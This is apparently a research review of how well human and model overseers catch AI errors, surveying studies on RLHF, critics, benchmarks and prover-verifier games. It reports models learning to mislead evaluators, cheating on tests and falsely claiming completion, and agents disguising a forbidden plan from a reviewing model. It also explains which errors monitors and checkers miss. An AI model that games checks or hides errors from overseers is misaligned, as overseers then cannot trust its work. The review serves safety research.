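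Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human code with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Simpler code should be easier to review, but security faults may take specialist knowledge to spot, so the comparison doesn't show which code a reviewer could check more effectively.

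Trębacz and colleagues reported a lower catch rate for code from the newer Codex system than for human code, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement. OpenAI built both the reviewer and Codex, so shared weaknesses could explain part of the difference. In research, people may also find unfamiliar kinds of mistake harder to spot.

### Mistakes that change from one attempt to the next

Some evidence does suggest that models' failures are less systematic than these overlaps imply. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into a part that repeats (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance):

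error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of a model's total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its failures follow no consistent pattern. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when capable models fail at complex tasks, the failures will often look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

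Incoherent mistakes are easier to find by repetition. A model might get a question wrong 40% of the time, choosing equally among four wrong answers when it does. If its first answer is wrong, a second attempt gives that same answer with probability 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. Comparing two attempts therefore exposes 90% of the errors, but also flags 40% of the correct answers. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer on every attempt, the comparison would expose nothing. Hägele and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at each science question: the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias stayed the same. They also point out that a model acting in the world often can't try again, because its actions are irreversible.

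But a mistake that varies between attempts can still occur on the kinds of task the reviewer checks poorly. The 49% in the first example depends only on how often the model is wrong on each kind of task, so it would be the same whether those mistakes repeated or varied. In the experiments, the questions that took the longest reasoning had the most incoherent failures, and the models also got more of those questions wrong.

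Consistent errors do not show that a model is trying to evade anyone. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it honestly, and the fact that different models agree on wrong answers suggests that many of their mistakes are of this kind. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose goals they considered well specified. They expect most of the error to be consistent when training rewards something other than what the developer wants.

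### What happens when the overseer changes

Honest mistakes do differ from selected and placed errors in that they don't move to other tasks when the overseer changes. Suppose the developer in the first example brings in a new reviewer, who also catches 95% of errors in 800 tasks and 40% in the other 200, but whose weak tasks are unrelated to how hard the model finds them. The model still makes the same 96 mistakes on average, and the new reviewer catches about 84% of them instead of 49%. A model that placed its errors, and could predict the new reviewer's weak tasks, would move the errors there and keep the catch rate at 40%.

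The developer's gain depends on finding a reviewer with different weaknesses. If the new reviewer did poorly on the same hard tasks as the old one, the catch rate would stay at 49%, and Kohli's panel suggests that a model from another company may often do poorly on many of the same items. Still, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from a different family was often more useful than self-checking or checking by a closely related model. Stronger models were worse at checking their own work but better at checking other families' work. This is compatible with the growing similarity that Goel and colleagues found, because a more capable checker can catch more errors overall even if more of the errors it misses are ones it shares with the model it checks.

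The mistakes stay the same only as long as training doesn't reward the model for getting past the new reviewer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can find and reproduce them.

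## Does training a model for approval leave the errors its overseer misses?

Training for approval discourages the errors a rater notices and rewards missed errors as if they were correct answers. In the file example, the crashes eventually disappear but the faulty directory test stays, even though the model never aims to deceive the rater.

The damage from training for approval depends on how often the model got the task right before training. Suppose a rater always notices some kinds of error and never notices others. Suppose also that training continues until the model gives only answers the rater approves, and that it raises the frequency of all those answers in the same proportion.

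| | Correct | Errors the rater notices | Errors the rater misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, before training | 80% | 19% | 1% | 95% |
| Easy tasks, after training | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Hard tasks, before training | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| Hard tasks, after training | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

On the easy tasks, the catch rate drops to zero because the model has almost stopped making mistakes, so the developer has little reason for concern. On the hard tasks, three in four of the answers the rater approved were wrong even before training, and after training the model gives only answers that the rater approves. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, the share of correct answers rises from 42.5% to 62%, and the rater's approval rises from 50.5% to 100%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see real progress but miss that wrong answers the rater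 accepts also rise, from 8% of all answers to 38%.

Real training can do better or worse than this. A model that learns from correct solutions may pick up a skill that also removes some of the errors the rater misses. It may also learn to present its work more persuasively, so that the rater misses errors they would have noticed before.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

The example assumes that the rater misses the same errors every time. If the rater instead missed a random 20% of errors through inattention, every kind of error would still score lower on average than a correct answer, so training would still favour correct answers.

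The same distinction matters when automatic checks replace the rater, as they often do for code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program on every attempt. Studies of noisy rewards usually model verdicts that flip at random, independently each time. The paper cites a finding that training tolerates up to 15% of such random noise with little loss, but this does not show that training tolerates a test that always lets the same bug through. In the studies that *Checking the Checkers* surveys, random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas errors that the model can learn to trigger make its progress stall or collapse.

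In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers deliberately built such faults into a checker. One version accepted wrong numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. As training went on, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose close to 100%. Another version halved that range by accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the model trained on it ended up worse, probably because the one-sided range pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. A developer who chose the checker with the higher catch rate before training would therefore have ended up with the worse model.

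When the checker is a language model, its approval can also become a less reliable sign of correctness as training continues. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model according to an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy improved strongly at first. When the researchers kept training well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Its reasoning had become formulaic and mostly unrelated to the task, so a person reading it might well have noticed the problem. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

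These experiments show that a model can learn an automatic checker's weak spots. It is harder to study whether a model learns people's weak spots, because a model in training rarely gets feedback directly from people. It usually learns from a reward model, and an error that the reward model misses may still look absurd to a person.

### A study with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect occurs when the overseer is human. They describe their work as the first systematic study of models that become misleading without anyone intending it.

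The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model gets a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), then picks one of two possible answers and argues for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per program.

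Wen and colleagues first trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, to imitate good answers. They then applied RLHF with three rewards. For reading, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

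The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through a freelancing site and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer. They earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers counted a verdict as approval only if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that the answer was right.

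| | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The catch rate fell from 59% to 35% on one set of reading questions, from 53% to 30% on the other, and from 70% to 52% on the programs. An evaluator who guessed between the two answers to each reading question would have caught about half of the model's wrong answers, so after RLHF the evaluators did worse than guessing on those answers.

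Wen and colleagues calculated the first column only from questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. This rules out the harmless explanation in the table of easy and hard tasks, that the catch rate fell because the model had fixed its obvious mistakes and only the hard questions were left. The evaluators put no less effort into the programs written after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result doesn't come from a few easily misled evaluators.

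The programs suggest how the model got past the evaluators. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The one written before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Programs written after RLHF also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure. Evaluators found them harder to read and so relied more on tests, which the model had learned to pass. These programs also contained fewer of the lines that evaluators checked first, such as those that might read past the end of a list.

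The model invented evidence on the reading questions even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for true correctness and had evaluators judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased far less than under the original reward. For the programs, this is fairly clean evidence that the flawed reward caused the effect. The reading comparison is less clean because the true-correctness reward ignored the model's argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. Rewarding both correctness and good arguments might have given a different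 result.

### A detector that worked on deliberate deception

The study also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, not its output, to estimate whether something is wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

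Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to their own programming model, added a more flexible classifier and searched for the best settings. The result was little better than guessing.

A likely reason is that the sleeper agent has two distinct behaviours and a trigger that switches between them. The switch may leave a trace that a probe can find. A model that writes a faulty program because training never penalised the fault may have no such trace, since it could produce its right and wrong programs by the same process. It may not contain the information that the program is wrong. If so, testing a detector on a model trained to deceive tells a developer little about whether it will find selected errors. The experiment covered only one type of probe and one small model, so it doesn't show that selected errors are undetectable from a model's internals.

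### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the study and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the program cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o rated nearly 90% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model never received the story. On most questions, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was little left to learn except how to sound convincing. When the three researchers ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

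They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. That pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text.

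In a reply that Chandna and colleagues posted on a forum with their critique, Wen and colleagues defend the flaws in the reward as part of the design. They say they wanted to imitate people who have too little time to check an answer against a long text, and that they neither asked the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so. They note that popular training software also cuts off long inputs.

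The critique does weaken the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The reward model didn't have the passage that the evaluators had, so the experiment shows what happens when the overseer in training knows far less than the person who later checks the work. Companies that train models carefully would try to avoid this. In their paper, Wen and colleagues presented the setup as standard and didn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage.

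But the repeat experiment doesn't show that good training leaves the catch rate intact. Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy but did not run the human part of the study, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 28% of wrong answers evaluators would have caught. As the example with easy and hard tasks shows, accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to find.

The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the programs' length, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The catch rate fell from 70% to 52%, measured with ten evaluators and one small model from 2024. The researchers also designed the reward to rely on simple tests, as the evaluators tended to. The experiment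 therefore demonstrates the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to how large the drop would be elsewhere.

Both sides accept that the mechanism exists. Chandna and colleagues say that training on approval from users, rather than paid raters, has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

### When the output is research

Developers often find out about a missed bug when the program fails. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) examine the proposal that AI agents should take over research into making their more capable successors safe. Waiting for a failure to reveal mistakes in this research may be too late. The research would end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not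 scheming themselves.

The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about how a stronger model will behave in use. If developers train agents on human verdicts about these tasks, the agents learn what reviewers find convincing, and the errors left in their research are mainly those that reviewers overlook. Other sciences have often recovered from shared errors of judgement, as physicists did when experiments and a new theory led them to give up the luminiferous aether. Safety researchers may discover such an error only after a dangerous model has been released.

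They expect errors in the agents' research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because some will be unlike any that people make. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

But strangeness alone doesn't hide an error, as the survey of bugs from early code models suggested. Training for approval should also remove any strange mistake that reviewers notice. The strange mistakes that survive would be those that look like good work, as a clear, descriptive file name does.

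Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how reviewers combine results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, they could all be wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who checks each paper separately may never question that assumption. Agents that share training data and methods are more likely to share such assumptions.

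They cite figures from developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks as evidence that today's models already make such errors. According to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the model tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished the task in 29% of samples. An impossible task is the extreme case of the hard tasks in the first table, because no correct answer exists and only a wrong one can win approval.

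The figures measure how often the models behave this way, not how often an overseer fails to notice. Someone who knows a task is impossible can recognise every claim of success as false, but an ordinary user may not know that. The figures also don't include versions of the models that weren't trained for approval, so they can't show that such training caused the behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch, and are concerned about harder tasks in future.

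The central claim, that reviewers would miss more errors in agents' research than in comparable human research, remains untested. People also write papers to satisfy reviewers, so the argument depends on approval having shaped agents more than it shapes people. Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that could help test the claim. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a project finished after the agents' training data ends, then compare the agents' continuation with what the human researchers did. They could have non-experts review work in a field where experts know the right answer. They could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team looks for them, although this would measure how well the team finds deliberately placed errors rather than errors left by training.

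### Letting a benchmark decide

Developers can avoid training on flawed human verdicts by giving agents only tasks that a benchmark can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite this restriction as a reason their kind of automated research is comparatively safe.

Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) out of small open models. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks for the target fault. It repeated this for up to two days. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. This is good evidence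 against the simplest version of the concern, that the agents learn only to satisfy particular tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains did not carry over.

A benchmark is still an overseer, though, and can miss errors. *Automation collapse*, an earlier essay, argues that if people accept an AI-designed safety method because it does well in experiments, they need a reason to believe those experiments would have exposed an unsafe one, just as they would for a method designed by people. In Chen and colleagues' study, language models graded some of the benchmarks, so those scores may share the weaknesses of model judges.

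Their check for side effects shows how selection can favor errors that an overseer misses. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. With 200 test questions on following instructions, the score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points for a method to fail. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop is large enough to rule out chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse in ability and doesn't show that ability is unchanged. The search could therefore select methods that made the model worse at following instructions, as long as the drop was too small for the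 check to detect, whether or not any agent intended this.

They similarly caution that their results cover faults that existing tests can measure and may not extend to the open-ended research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Another version of the study has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. This counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised, so the true rate depends on how much it missed. In 26 of the 39, the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark. None of the 39 became the method that Chen and colleagues reported for a fault. In 8 of the cases,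 the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed its proposals. One agent wrote in its reasoning about such a plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". These attempts are closer to placed errors than to selected ones.

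## How often are errors caught when people have hidden them on purpose?

To test directly whether hidden errors are harder to catch than honest mistakes, researchers can show both to the same reviewer. Few experiments do this, and in those that do, the hidden errors also differ from the honest ones in other ways, such as subject, severity or how the researchers collected them. Human reviewers did worse on hidden bugs in code. Language models rejected work with hidden errors more often than work with honest ones, but they also rejected far more correct work.

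### Bugs inserted into code

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had an existing critic model review the altered code three times, and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but they say it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

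Human reviewers wrote complete critiques less often for the inserted bugs than for the comparison set of already-found bugs, even though the inserted bugs were more severe on average. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

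Part of the difference between the two sets comes from how the researchers collected them. Take the earlier example with five kinds of bug, in which the reviewer catches 92% of honest mistakes. If a developer tests this reviewer only on honest mistakes that a similar reviewer has already found, each error's share becomes proportional to P(e)d(e), and the catch rate rises to 94%. If the developer instead keeps only the honest mistakes that the reviewer misses at least once in three independent tries, each share becomes proportional to

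P(e)(1 − d(e)³)

and the catch rate falls to 75%. Nobody designed any of these errors to deceive, yet the two rates differ by 19 percentage points. A gap between inserted bugs and already-found bugs therefore doesn't measure how much deliberate hiding adds.

Inserted bugs could also be unrealistically easy to catch if the editing left traces. To check this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, so there was no obvious trace, though larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

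Training on inserted bugs also helped CriticGPT catch natural ones, but its advantage over people was smaller on natural bugs. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural bugs that had already been found. These preferences also reflect style and conciseness, so they don't translate directly into catch rates. In an automated evaluation, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both sets. The researchers suspect that raters gave less consistent feedback when they had no known bug to check a critique against.

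The training also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without an added search step that generates several critiques and picks the best, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on bugs that had already been found. ChatGPT had received more training, however, and CriticGPT did better than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar amount. Still, training a reviewer on the bugs that contractors think of hiding may make it less likely to mention other kinds.

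Neither set contains natural errors that a human rater had missed. To look for some, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and neither figure measures the share of errors caught. But the result does show that a different kind of reviewer can find some of the errors that a first one misses.

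Most of the code in these tests was short and all in one place. OpenAI has since reported that a newer reviewer caught a larger share of errors, and a smaller share of its reports were false, when it had access to the whole codebase and could run the code.

### Misleading summaries

An earlier OpenAI experiment measured how often people find a deliberately hidden flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid reviewers to criticise summaries that answered questions about one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Each question had a summary written by a model, an honest one written by a person, and a misleading one written by the same person.

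The researchers told the writers of misleading summaries to make them clearly wrong, but in ways that would take a reader a long time to notice. A summary might contradict something the text only implied, or leave out an important but easily overlooked detail. Reviewers who had not seen the text before then criticised the summaries with no time limit, either unaided or with up to eight critiques written by a model.

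The writer of each misleading summary recorded its intended flaw and later checked whether the reviewers had found it. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, each with a standard error of about 5 points.

Nobody knows how many natural flaws there were, so an equivalent rate can't be calculated for them. Reviewers reported at least one flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries without help and in 78% with help. These figures are higher than the 27% and 45% for the misleading summaries, but any flaw counted, however minor, whereas reviewers of a misleading summary had to find a particular one. If every reported flaw were real, at least 78% of the model-written summaries would be flawed, and unaided reviewers would have found a flaw in at most 69% (54/78) of those. Even this limit is rough, since the writers of the misleading summaries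 judged more than a quarter of the critiques of them to be invalid.

The model's critiques also led reviewers to report more flaws in the honest human summaries, with an increase of about 50% overall. For misleading summaries, the writers considered 73% of critiques valid when reviewers had no help and 71% when they had it, so the extra critiques were not mostly spurious. The help therefore worked for both hidden and natural flaws.

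However, the model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of people who served as reviewers. Saunders and colleagues say it was unlikely to raise an objection nobody in that pool would have thought of. It could remind a reviewer of something they had overlooked, but would probably be less useful against a flaw hidden where none of them would look.

### Hidden errors and language-model reviewers

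Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built several collections of correct and flawed solutions that allow a similar comparison for language models. They made the errors in different ways:

- The medical errors are natural. A version of GPT-4 answered exam questions, and the researchers chose mainly questions that it got wrong.
- For mathematics and science, GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result by hand.
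- For harder science questions, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and specialists, most of them with PhDs, revised or rewrote most of the drafts. They aimed for errors that would fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.
- For code, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into a working program, and the researchers kept the program only if GPT-4 then failed to recognise it as faulty.

The table gives each model's catch rate, followed in brackets by the share of correct solutions that it wrongly rejected.

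| Reviewer | Natural medical errors | Errors inserted by GPT-4 | Errors hidden by experts | Bugs that GPT-4 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% (6%) | 94% (47%) | 96% (62%) | 90% (40%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% (5%) | 95% (32%) | 92% (42%) | 93% (19%) |
| GPT-4o | 48% (2%) | 82% (29%) | 75% (34%) | 58% (18%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% (0%) | 85% (35%) | 68% (46%) | 64% (29%) |
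| o3-mini | 78% (0%) | 99% (23%) | 96% (45%) | 98% (3%) |

All five models rejected a larger share of the solutions with expert-hidden errors than of those with natural medical errors. But they also rejected a third or more of the correct solutions to the same science questions, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that hidden errors are easier to catch. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate corrects for this, so that a reviewer who rejects work at random scores zero. On this measure, all five models do worse on the hidden errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 50 points on the natural errors and 34 on the hidden ones, and o3-mini scores 78 and 51, but the difference is small for GPT-4o (46 and 41) and Llama (24 and 22).

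This doesn't show that hiding caused the difference, because the subjects also differ. The medical answers came from questions that GPT-4 found hard, and other models may share its gaps in medical knowledge. A model reviewing a science solution can also reject it without finding the hidden error, by working out the answer itself and seeing that the two answers differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the solutions with expert-hidden errors but correctly identified the first error in only 53%. Some of these failures may be due to ambiguity about which error comes first, since o3-mini agreed with the specialists only 74% of the time even when the researchers showed it the correct solution beside the flawed one.

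The code results show that the share of errors caught depends heavily on which reviewer the errors were selected to evade. GPT-4 had missed all of these bugs. GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company, caught 58% of them, while o3-mini and human programmers each caught 98%. o3-mini might well have caught fewer if the bugs had been selected to evade it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, for the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*. The best model identified the error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, up from 66% for the best earlier model. For errors that experts had hidden, the best score rose only from 65% to 69%, a gain that could be due to chance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better on both kinds of error.

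Errors were hardest to identify when the conclusion was still correct. Recchia and colleagues also collected faulty explanations of why a program did or didn't work. When an explanation reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified its flaw 77% of the time and human experts 60% of the time. When the explanation reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the rates fell to 40% and 26%. Part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as the flaw, but someone who wanted to hide a faulty argument could plausibly benefit from attaching it to a conclusion the reviewer can confirm.

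### Fraud and error in company accounts

Auditors have long had to look for both accidental errors, such as a figure copied into the wrong column, and deliberate fraud. Fraud is usually harder to find because the person responsible can forge an invoice, leave out a transaction or persuade a colleague to confirm a false story. These steps corrupt the evidence that would have exposed an honest error. A model that adds a misleading comment to its code would do something similar.

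The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has a separate standard on fraud, ISA 240, which it revised in July 2025. According to the IAASB's announcement (2025), the revision emphasises "a fraud lens" when auditors identify and assess risks. Applied to code review, this would mean asking where a model could hide a fault if it wanted to, which a record of its honest mistakes may not reveal. The revised standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025), so it is too early to know whether it helps auditors find more fraud.

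Records of fraud cases can't supply a catch rate either. Surveys can measure what share of known frauds external auditors uncovered, but this share depends on how many other people find first. Suppose that employees report 900 of 1,000 frauds before the audit, and the auditors find 50 of the remaining 100. The auditors account for only 5% of known frauds (50 of 950), even though they caught half of those that remained. If employees instead report 100 and the auditors find 100 of the remaining 900, the auditors account for half of known frauds but caught only 11% of those that remained. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many frauds were never discovered. A developer who counts what share of its known bugs were found in code review faces the same problem.

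### When a stronger model hides the errors

If a reviewer finds only 27% of the flaws that people hide, a model that could produce the same flaws could keep the catch rate at 27% or lower. A high catch rate is less informative, because the people in these experiments had time to try only a few ideas, while a model might search through thousands.

An experiment by McAleese and colleagues, in which nobody deliberately hid bugs, suggests that extensive search could still make errors harder to catch. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to programming-contest problems to find pairs in which one solution passed the contest's tests and the other failed. The problems were hard enough that people struggled to tell which was which. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The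 researchers suspect this was because they had used much more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them.

A model's hidden errors might also differ in kind from the ones people invent. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ considerably from a model's natural errors, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the flaws in their study may not resemble those of a deceptive model. Both groups suggest training models to produce the errors instead.

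The overseer may improve as well, especially with help from an equally capable model. Saunders and colleagues found that people reported flaws less often in larger models' summaries, but that the larger models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This gives some reason to hope that model critiques can keep up with harder errors. However, the models had learned only by imitating human examples and were not trying to hide anything, and the researchers don't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning. They also found signs that models could sometimes recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. A human reviewer would then have a warning but no specific flaw to check.

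## What happens when a model is trained to produce errors that pass the check?

Researchers can train a model to write wrong answers that a particular overseer accepts, rather than asking people to hide errors. These answers reveal the overseer's weak spots, and researchers can use them to train a better overseer. A developer who does this needs to know whether the new overseer is also better at catching honest mistakes, and whether it can catch errors written to fool it by a model it has never trained against.

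### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment at OpenAI, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the *prover*, writes a solution step by step. A smaller model, the *verifier*, scores the solution and should give correct solutions higher scores. The small verifier stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable model.

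The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the *sneaky* role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The researchers take each solution's score and subtract the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is the result, the reward is

R = a × V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

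where a is +1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions, and the verifier gives the two wrong ones scores of 5 and 1 and the two correct ones 4 and −2. The average is 2, so the convincing wrong solution earns 3 and the convincing correct one loses 2. The other two lose 1 each, whether right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues chose this flat penalty to put being convincing ahead of suiting the role.

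In each round of the game, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using an equal number of each. They then train the prover against that verifier and add its new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. If a later round is harder for the sneaky prover, that is because the verifier has trained on solutions from earlier rounds.

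The idea comes from a 2021 paper by Anil and others. Kirchner and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of an idealised version, in which the prover can be any function, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution. Training real language models doesn't guarantee this result, so how close they get has to be tested experimentally.

### How the sneaky solutions changed

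In the first few rounds, the verifier eventually scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, a cut-off that rejected 90% of the wrong solutions would also reject 90% of the correct ones. The verifier then couldn't separate this prover's wrong solutions from correct ones, however well it detected other errors.

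Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to reach this point. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round once it got there, so their main result is how much training it took to beat the verifier. It doesn't give a catch rate that a developer could rely on against a more persistent model.

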